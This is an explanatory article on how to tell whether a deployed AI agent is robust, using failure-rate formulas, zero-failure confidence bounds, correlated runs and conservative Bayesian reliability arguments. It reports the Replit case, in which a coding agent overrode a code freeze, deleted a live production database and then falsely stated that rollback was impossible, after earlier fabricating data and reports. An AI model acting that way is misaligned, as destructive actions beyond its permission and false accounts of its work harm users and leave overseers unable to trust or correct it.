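# How to tell whether a deployed AI agent is robust under stress or has only failed rarely so far

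## What separates a robust agent from one that rarely fails?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing database records, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the term has no standard definition: OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own steps. The tools matter most for safety because an action can do damage that is hard to undo.

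A deployed agent with few or no failures on record may cope well with difficult conditions, or it may have hardly faced any. While conditions stay easy, both kinds of agent will have much the same record. The difference appears when conditions get harder, which is often when failures do the most harm.

### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described the software he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. The first week went well. On 12 July he posted about a prototype finished in a few hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to a news story in The Register (AI Incident Database, *Report 5578*, 2025).

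Then the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. According to SaaStr's own account, this happened after nine days and more than 100 hours of use, and it removed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred any changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters among the instructions the agent overrode. The agent could reach the live data because development and live use shared a single database, which had not occurred to Lemkin. Afterwards the agent produced messages stating that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

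Most of this rests on one user's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The cause is less certain. The usual explanation, that database queries came back empty and the agent "panicked", comes from the agent's own output, which was wrong about the rollback. The published accounts also don't give the number of tasks the agent had completed by then, for Lemkin or for anyone else, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Similar reports continue to appear. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

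### Failures, incidents and stress

A *failure* is a run in which the agent breaks a stated requirement. The requirement has to be stated first because a single run can meet one and break another. Lemkin reported no breach of "never destroy live data" before the deletion, but he had already found the agent breaking "report results truthfully" with invented data and false reports that covered up bugs. The taxonomy of computer failures in *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, includes both failures to meet a specification and failures that occur because the specification described the intended function badly. If nobody had written down a rule about live data, a count of broken rules would have missed the deletion.

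An *incident* is a failure in use that somebody noticed and recorded. Other definitions are narrower. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves the word for events that led to actual harm and calls potentially harmful events hazards. Incident records can also get details wrong. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

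The *failure rate* is the share of runs that fail under a stated mix of conditions. An agent's *operating conditions* are the mix of tasks, inputs, tools and users it meets in ordinary use. *Stress* means conditions harder than these, such as tool faults, altered inputs, pressure to break rules, or attack. An unexpected empty result from a database during a code freeze would be fairly mild stress.

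*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international standard. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A good record in ordinary use is direct evidence of reliability under those conditions, but it is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it includes harder conditions too. NIST adds that a robust system should keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. Robustness therefore means a low failure rate, and limited harm from failures, across a stated range of stress.

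The requirements for a robust agent have to include doing its job as well as behaving stably. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of an image classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture. No change to the input can shift its answer, but it is useless. Likewise, an agent that declined every task would never delete a database, but it would not do its job.

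*Resilience* is the ability to detect a fault or error, limit its effects and recover. In Lemkin's case, the recovery came from the platform's rollback function and a user who tried it despite the agent's output. SaaStr writes that the agent's false message nearly prevented the recovery.

### How conditions add up to a failure rate

Divide everything an agent may meet into separate conditions, so that each task falls under exactly one of them. Write pᵢ for the share of tasks that fall under condition i, and fᵢ for the agent's failure rate within that condition. The overall failure rate F is then

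F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₘfₘ

where m is the number of conditions and the shares p add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues use this sum for classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier errs within each cell, and weight each estimate by how often inputs fall in that cell. Software engineers call the set of weights the operational profile. In a demonstration on points in a square, Zhao and colleagues used a 250-by-250 grid. Nobody can divide an agent's work so finely, so its conditions will be coarse, such as "a tool times out" or "a web page contains planted instructions". Some conditions will be missing because nobody has thought of them.

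In the formula, the failure rates f describe the agent and any safeguards around it, while the shares p describe its surroundings. A count of failures in ordinary use estimates only the total. That total can be near zero because failure rates are low in every condition, or because a condition with a very high failure rate almost never occurs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy on benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They cite the Replit deletion among cases where agents judged capable in internal assessments later failed in deployment. They propose measuring reliability along four dimensions instead of one.

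### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents, A and B, manage customer records under the requirement that they delete nothing without approval. Stress occurs in 1 task in 100,000. Outside it neither agent ever fails. Under stress A fails 80% of the time and B 1%. The formula gives

- for A, 0.00001 × 0.80 = 0.000008, or 8 failures in a million tasks;
- for B, 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 failure in ten million.

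If tasks are independent, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 10,000 tasks, that chance is about 92% for A and 99.9% for B, so a clean record is very likely from either agent. An operator who initially thought A and B equally likely should raise the probability of B only to about 52% after seeing that record. The record is weak evidence because it probably includes no stressed tasks. The chance that 10,000 tasks include even one is just under 10%.

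More volume helps, but slowly. A's chance of a clean record would drop to 5% only after some 375,000 tasks. (A confidence bound turns this kind of reasoning into an upper limit on the failure rate.)

If each agent faces twenty tasks under stress, A's chance of passing all of them is 0.2²⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁴, and B's is 0.99²⁰, about 82%. Three tasks would usually be enough to tell them apart, since A would pass all three less than 1% of the time and B 97% of the time. A single failure in twenty would not count heavily against B, which has an 18% chance of at least one, while A would fail about sixteen on average.

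| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under stress | 80% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate, stress in 1 task in 100,000 | 8 in a million | 1 in ten million |
| Chance of 10,000 clean tasks in ordinary use | 92% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 20 clean stressed tests | about 1 in 10¹⁴ | 82% |
| Overall failure rate, stress in 1 task in 10 | 8% | 0.1% |

The example makes the tester's job easier by including only one kind of stress, which the tester knows and can reproduce. Twenty runs without a failure under tool timeouts would reveal little about how an agent handles planted instructions. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes analysis under normal conditions as necessary but insufficient, and acknowledges that all tools for analysing robustness ultimately depend on some human decisions. Those decisions surely include which abnormal conditions to test.

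### Why stress can become more common after release

The table's last row shows what happens if the share of tasks that involve stress rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A then fails 8% of its tasks, ten thousand times its earlier rate, though A itself hasn't changed. Its chance of getting through the next hundred tasks without a failure is about 1 in 4,000, compared with about 90% for B.

A jump of that size is an illustration rather than a forecast, but the mix of tasks can shift for ordinary reasons, such as a change in users. According to The Register, Replit promoted its product with an operations manager who had "0 coding skills". An experienced developer might have checked that test data and live data were separate before giving an agent access to either. As a product spreads to people who do not know to check, a larger share of its tasks may start from a hazardous set-up.

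The tools an agent uses also change. Rabanser and colleagues point out that while an agent is deployed, operators migrate databases, suppliers change the format of the data their software returns, and developers update tool libraries. Such a change can be trivial to a human reader, as when a date that used to appear as 2025-01-15 now appears as Jan 15, 2025. But in one day, a format that appeared in almost none of the agent's tasks can appear in almost all of them, and the agent's record from before the update contains almost no evidence of how often it fails under the new format.

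Attackers are a different matter. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish natural disturbances, which arise spontaneously where a system operates, from adversarial ones, which somebody constructs to make the system err. Bad weather does not seek out the condition an agent handles worst. An attacker does, and then produces that condition as often as possible. If a share a of all tasks comes from attackers who have found the weakest condition, with failure rate f*, the overall rate becomes

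F = (1 − a) × F₀ + a × f*

where F₀ is the failure rate on everyone else's tasks. With attackers behind 1 task in 100, A's failure rate is about 0.8%, a thousand times what it was. B's also rises a thousandfold, but only to about 1 in 10,000. The original rarity of the condition protects neither agent, and what remains is the failure rate within it.

Operators can also reduce the risk of harm by restricting what an agent can change. According to its documentation, Replit now gives every app separate development and production databases, and the agent cannot modify the production one. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user approves them and publishes the app, but a destructive command during development now affects only test data. This makes the platform safer, but it is little evidence of whether the agent has become less likely to issue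 such a command. A clean record since the change would be evidence about the agent and the barrier together, so it would not carry over to a platform without the barrier.

### Robust to what?

Robustness is relative to a stated range of conditions. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes it as a matter of degree, which makes it a mistake to sort systems into robust and non-robust. Tamponi and colleagues recommend asking which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand, and they warn that a system robust in one context may not be robust in another. For example, resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecasting model.

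The claim "Agent B is robust" is therefore incomplete. A testable version would be "Agent B deletes records without approval in at most 1% of runs where a database query unexpectedly returns nothing." Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much harm a deletion would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

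## How much does a record without failures prove?

Suppose an operator wants to show that Agent B deletes records without approval in at most 1% of runs where a database query unexpectedly returns nothing. If the agent completes 100 such runs and deletes nothing, that isn't enough, because an agent that fails 2% of the time would still complete 100 runs without a failure about 13% of the time. The operator needs 299 runs without a failure to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence.

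### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the agent's true failure rate. As before, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a failure rate above this value would complete n runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper confidence bound.

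The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The researchers consider it accurate enough for more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

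| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Failures expected in a million later runs at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | about 3 |

The last column gives a worst case, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is pessimistic, and that combining several bounds makes the result more so. Suppose an operator splits an agent's work into ten equally common conditions and records 1,000 clean runs in each. The bound for each condition is 0.3%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 0.3%. But pooling all 10,000 clean runs gives a bound of 0.03%. The average is ten times too high because it assumes that all ten failure rates are at their upper limits at once.

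The more familiar error bar, 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) on either side of the observed failure rate p̂, is useless when there are no failures. p̂ is then zero, so the error bar has no width and the agent appears perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found error bars of this kind on a 20-question test of tool use. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

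The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate at the bound would have a 5% chance of a record this clean. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would depend on what one believed before the test. A company with twenty agents at the bound should expect one of them to have a clean record, and it could advertise that one. The calculation is therefore valid only if somebody chose the agent and the test before seeing the results.

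### How many clean runs a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the length of record that a claim requires:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* to plan tests of software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. For example, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%, the software must correctly flag about 600 under-age customers in a row. The researchers call the formula an empirical rule of thumb because it assumes that every customer is equally hard to classify, though a 17-year-old is harder to classify than a 12-year-old.

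When the record contains failures, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing that many or fewer. Joshi (2023), in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments*, gives the formula in terms of success rates. In terms of the failure rate, with f failures in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, …, f

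where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. This is the upper end of the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. With f = 0 only one term remains and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. Otherwise a computer has to solve it, but for long records the answer is close to 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
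|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005), a study of how engineers assess nuclear reactors, gives almost the same figures for the first row (297, 472 and 626), calculated with a slightly different formula.

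One failure raises the bound by a little under 60%, so a long record with a failure in it can be better evidence than a short clean one. One failure in 10,000 runs gives a bound of 0.047%, while 1,000 runs without any give 0.3%. The bottom row shows the practical limit of the method. At ten minutes a run, 3 million runs would take 57 years end to end. An operator can run thousands in parallel, but would still have to pay for them and check every result. (Sampling methods that concentrate on dangerous cases can reduce the number.)

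Published bounds can be hard to compare for two reasons. Many programs return a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends and so raises the upper limit after n clean runs from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer alternatives, though for a safety claim an interval that is too wide is at least cautious.

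A bound may also cover only some of a system's runs. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates one-sided exact bounds for AI systems on 375 test cases, after using separate data to set the rules for which cases go to review. Each bound applies only to the cases that the system handles without review. For the rest, the calculation uses an assumed success rate, which has no confidence level. The combined figure is not a measurement of the whole system, because nobody tested the reviewers' success rate.

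### From one run to a whole deployment

A user may care about the chance that the next run fails, which is p. A company running the agent for many users is more likely to care about the chance that any of N runs fails, which is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an agent fails in 1 run in 10,000, a person who gives it 20 tasks a week has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure in a year. A company with a thousand such people has an 86% chance of at least one failure in a single week. The person may reasonably call the agent reliable, while the company needs a procedure for handling its failures.

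The largest deployments are far bigger than that. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users of its agent Codex. If each user gave it only one task a week, a failure rate of 1 in a million would mean an average of five failures a week and a 99.3% chance of at least one. To keep the chance of any failure in a week below 5%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million. To support a claim of that rate from ordinary use, the agent would have to complete 5 million tasks a week for more than a year without a failure.

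The formula also implies that a clean record guarantees little about the next stretch of the same length. If the true failure rate were at the bound, n further runs would, by definition, have a 95% chance of including a failure. Pál and Makai found a similar problem with a reactor safety rule that takes the largest of 58 simulated results as a limit meant to cover at least 95% of all results. They drew 1,000 further sets of 58 from the same artificial distribution, and in 224 of them the largest result exceeded the limit. They consider this a weakness of the rule and ask for a larger safety margin. But the rule only restricts the share of results above the limit, so some results will still exceed it.

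### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations treat each run as an independent draw. That assumption no longer holds when many runs share something besides the model that affects their chance of failing, such as a prompt template, a customer's database, a server or a version of a tool. Sharing only the model does not break the assumption, provided the claim is about that model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault from August 2025 that initially sent 0.8% of requests for one of the company's models to the wrong type of server, which made the responses worse. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If each request had been routed independently, a user who sent 500 would have had only a 2% chance of avoiding the fault. If all 500 had gone to the same server as the first, the chance would have been 99.2%, and 500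 good responses would have been about as informative as one. The actual chance was between these two figures.

A standard correction replaces the number of runs with an effective number. If the runs fall into clusters of m runs each, then

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. It is 0 if runs in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 clean runs, made up of 100 runs on each of 100 prompt templates:

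| Correlation within a template | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | about 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | about 920 | 0.33% |
| 0.3 | about 330 | 0.92% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the number of independent runs the record is equivalent to. The correction is approximate, but a more direct argument gives nearly the same answer for a correlation of 0.3. If a flaw makes the agent fail 30% of its runs on some templates, a hundred runs of any affected template would almost certainly reveal it. A hundred templates without failures therefore put the affected share below about 3%, and the overall failure rate below 30% of that, or about 0.9%. Another hundred runs of each template would barely change this limit, but new templates would lower it if the agent also passed them.

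Repeated runs of an agent on the same question can be highly correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. They found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the level of difficulty. At a correlation of 0.77, 3,392 runs on 53 questions give about as much information about average performance as 68 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues consider high correlation desirable because it means that the agent behaves consistently on a given question, but this consistency also means that repeated runs add less evidence.

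Repeats are still useful. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks under many settings, with five attempts per setting. In 42% of cases, the agent finished on some attempts and not on others. A single clean run on a template is therefore weak evidence even about that template.

Ordinary question-and-answer tests have the same problem when several questions concern one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that the true standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Dividing 9,622 by the square of that ratio gives the equivalent of roughly 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10, so the number of questions per passage does not determine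 it alone.

Mustahsan's and Miller's figures both concern wrong answers, which are common enough to measure. Forbidden actions, such as unapproved deletions, may cluster more or less than wrong answers do, and we can't learn which from a record without failures. Resampling the record doesn't help. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates the uncertainty in a score by drawing whole clusters at random, but if the record has no failures, neither will any sample drawn from it. The operator has to take ρ from a comparable agent or assume a value. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each cluster as a single observation.

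If failures cluster, a deployment with the same failure rate has fewer days with failures than the formula for N runs would give, but more failures on those days.

### When the conditions or the agent change

The bound applies to the mix of tasks in the record, and that mix can change quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

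Such shifts matter because success depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that coding agents complete research work without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves a model to users. If a team's work went from 90% monitoring and 10% writing serving code to an even split, the overall success rate would fall from 74% to 52% with no change in the agent. The same arithmetic applies to failures much worse than needing help, such as deleting a database.

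The agent can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around its models. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another added an instruction to keep answers short. The third introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. At first, the company could not reproduce the problems in its own use or tests.

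Strictly, the count should restart with every change that could affect the requirement. An agent with 10,000 clean runs, of which 500 came after the latest update, has a bound of 0.6% for its current version. The other 9,500 runs are evidence about earlier versions. The bound leaves out this evidence, and how much of it carries over depends on how similar the versions are. Wiedmann and colleagues point out that users set much of an agent's configuration themselves, so two people using the same version may not be using the same agent. In their main experiments, the information a user gave the agent mattered more than the size of the model.

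The bound also counts unnoticed failures as clean runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report gives "zero events". If checks catch only one failure in ten, then 10,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of 0.3%, ten times the usual 0.03%.

### What a long clean record rules out

A long record without failures is still useful evidence. An agent that fails in 1 run in 1,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 independent runs without a failure. An operator with such a record can therefore be confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for the mix of conditions in which it ran.

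The record also limits the failure rate within each condition. Condition i contributes pᵢfᵢ to the overall failure rate, its share of tasks times the failure rate within it, and that product cannot exceed the overall bound of 3/n. It follows that

fᵢ ≤ 3 / (n × pᵢ)

For 10,000 clean runs this gives:

| How common the condition is | Highest failure rate within it that the record allows |
|---|---|
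| 1 task in 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 task in 100 | 3% |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 100% |

If a condition comes up in fewer than about 1 task in 3,300, the agent could fail every time it occurs and still have this record. The stress that Agent A handled badly was about thirty times rarer than that.

If the logs show which runs took place under stress, the operator can skip estimating pᵢ and count those runs directly. For example, if a query unexpectedly returned nothing in thirty runs and the agent completed all thirty without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is about 10%, however many runs the full record contains.

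## Can earlier evidence make a shorter record enough?

An operator who needs a failure rate below 1 in a million and has 10,000 clean runs has 1/300 of the record required. But the operator usually has other evidence too. The agent may have passed other tests, its safeguards may be simple enough to inspect, or an older version may have run for a year without trouble. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have argued for decades about how much of a long record such evidence can replace.

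### Requirements too strict to test

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take 114 years.

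Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, does a similar calculation for self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse, and Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same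 fleet.

A widely used AI agent builds up runs much faster than a test fleet builds up miles, but it has no record of ordinary use before its release.

### Belief as a substitute for testing

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate, expressed as probabilities and known as a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. In their model, an assessor who starts with no relevant belief and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance that the next t hours are also clean at

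t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor has no prior belief about an agent's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failure. In the simplest calculation that includes a prior belief, the belief counts as b extra failure-free hours, added to the t₀ hours observed. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, therefore needs a prior belief equivalent to the other 999,000.

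Past success with similar products supports such a belief less than one might hope. If all n products of a development method have been good, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This figure also depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

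### Taking the worst prior

A full prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more detail than most assessors can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from a single belief: a probability c that the software has no fault capable of causing the failure in question. Without such a fault, every run is clean. With one, each run fails with an unknown probability p. The chance of r clean runs is then c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ʳ. Dividing the chance of r + n clean runs by the chance of r gives the chance that the next n runs are clean when the first r were:

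[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^(r+n)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^r]

The assessor knows nothing about p, so they use the value that gives the lowest chance of n more clean runs. That value is neither very high nor very low, because a system with a high p would probably have failed already, and one with a tiny p will probably survive the next n runs too. For c = 0.9 and n = r, that value is about 0.72/r, and the chance of another r clean runs is at least 97.4%.

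| Length of the next stretch | c = 50% | c = 90% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| As long as the record | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Ten times the record | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |

The guarantee never falls below c, however long the next stretch is, because a system without the fault never fails.

That makes the choice of c very important. People who certify aircraft software mostly examine requirements and code instead of counting failures, and Rushby and colleagues interpret this work as evidence for c. The industry's standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the lowest level these researchers list. To put a number on c, they proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address. The answer would still be a judgement,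 but others could challenge it.

### Growing a deployment in steps

Flight tests may provide 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may eventually make 100 million or more. According to Rushby and colleagues, certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months, a process known as bootstrapping.

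Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 clean runs and doubles its record at each stage, so that ten stages take it past a million runs. With c = 0.9, the chance of completing each stage without a failure is at least 97.4% at the start of that stage. The minimum chance of completing all ten without a failure is just over 90%. This is higher than the 77% obtained by multiplying the ten stage minimums, because no single failure probability p is the worst case at every stage.

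Bootstrapping limits how many people a faulty system can affect before anyone discovers the fault. It doesn't make the system less faulty, and a single relevant failure reduces c to zero.

### When clean runs lower confidence

These guarantees all assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who mostly accepts that assumption but has some doubt. As clean runs accumulate, the confidence this assessor can guarantee rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero.

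The fall comes from the extreme possibility that a system passes either every test or none. If the chance that it passes none is 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of a clean record over ten runs or ten million. Real tests could behave much like this if all the test cases were easy, or if the software that checks the results missed failures. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, which makes doubts about the test set-up more important.

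In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and is already 75% confident that it is at most 1 in 100,000. Adding a 5% suspicion of all-or-nothing behaviour gives approximately these guarantees:

| Clean runs | Minimum confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
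| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A system that fails 1 run in 100,000 should have failed about ten times in a million runs. A record this good no longer fits the assessor's starting belief, which leaves the all-or-nothing explanation. An even more reliable system would also explain the record, but the assessor claimed no evidence that the system was that reliable. The table therefore gives worst cases, and a reasonable person could be much more confident.

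A few failures can help, because a system that has both passed and failed can't be one that always passes or always fails. The guarantee can then approach certainty as the system completes more runs without failing. This happens slowly, though, and Salako and Zhao find that each extra failure requires a lot more testing.

Further testing is futile for some assessors. Salako and Zhao describe a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. If the assessor also gives at least a 30% probability to the runs being positively correlated, the confidence that testing can guarantee stays at about 70% after any number of clean tests. After a few isolated failures, that guaranteed confidence can be zero, however many clean runs follow. This happens if the assessor thinks positive correlation is at least as likely as the system having met its target. In either case, the assessor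 needs a different kind of evidence before running more tests.

Even slight doubts about whether test results are independent can matter. In one calculation with 100,000 tests and no failures, assigning a 0.35% probability to the results being positively correlated raised the 99% confidence bound on the failure rate from about 0.005% to 10%.

### What changes for an AI agent

Salako and Zhao don't allow for the possibility that a self-driving car is fault-free, because its software relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. The same objection applies to AI agents. A language model usually picks each word at random from several candidates, so it may have a small chance of taking a forbidden action even in a situation it has handled correctly a thousand times.

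Instead of a probability of having no fault, the assessor can state a confidence a that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for beliefs of this form. With just one such belief, it works out as the earlier minimum, with a in place of c, multiplied by (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent with 10,000 clean runs:

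| Next runs | 90% confident of no fault | 90% confident of at most 1 failure in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| 100,000 | 92.7% | 83.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.5% | 33.3% |

The change hardly matters for short stretches, but for long ones the guaranteed chance of no failures can fall toward zero. More clean runs don't prevent this. Even after a million, the guaranteed chance that the next million will also be clean is only 36%, because the stated belief still allows a failure rate of exactly 1 in a million. Bootstrapping therefore stalls once a stage has about as many runs as the agent might take to fail once.

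If the assessor could also justify 50% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 100 million, the 36% would rise to 82%. It is hard to see where the evidence for that would come from. The assessor of an agent needs support for a particular failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults at all, and does not directly support any particular rate above zero.

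The original argument may still work for the barriers around an agent. A permission check that keeps an agent out of the live database is conventional software, and may be small enough for an engineer to inspect completely. The check could then be the main evidence that the agent never deletes live data, though not that it never reports false results.

### What the log should record about a failure

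The details of a failure can greatly change how much more evidence the operator needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, distinguishing between these two kinds of failure doesn't change the guarantee. They calculate how many more failure-free decisions would restore 95% confidence after one failure.

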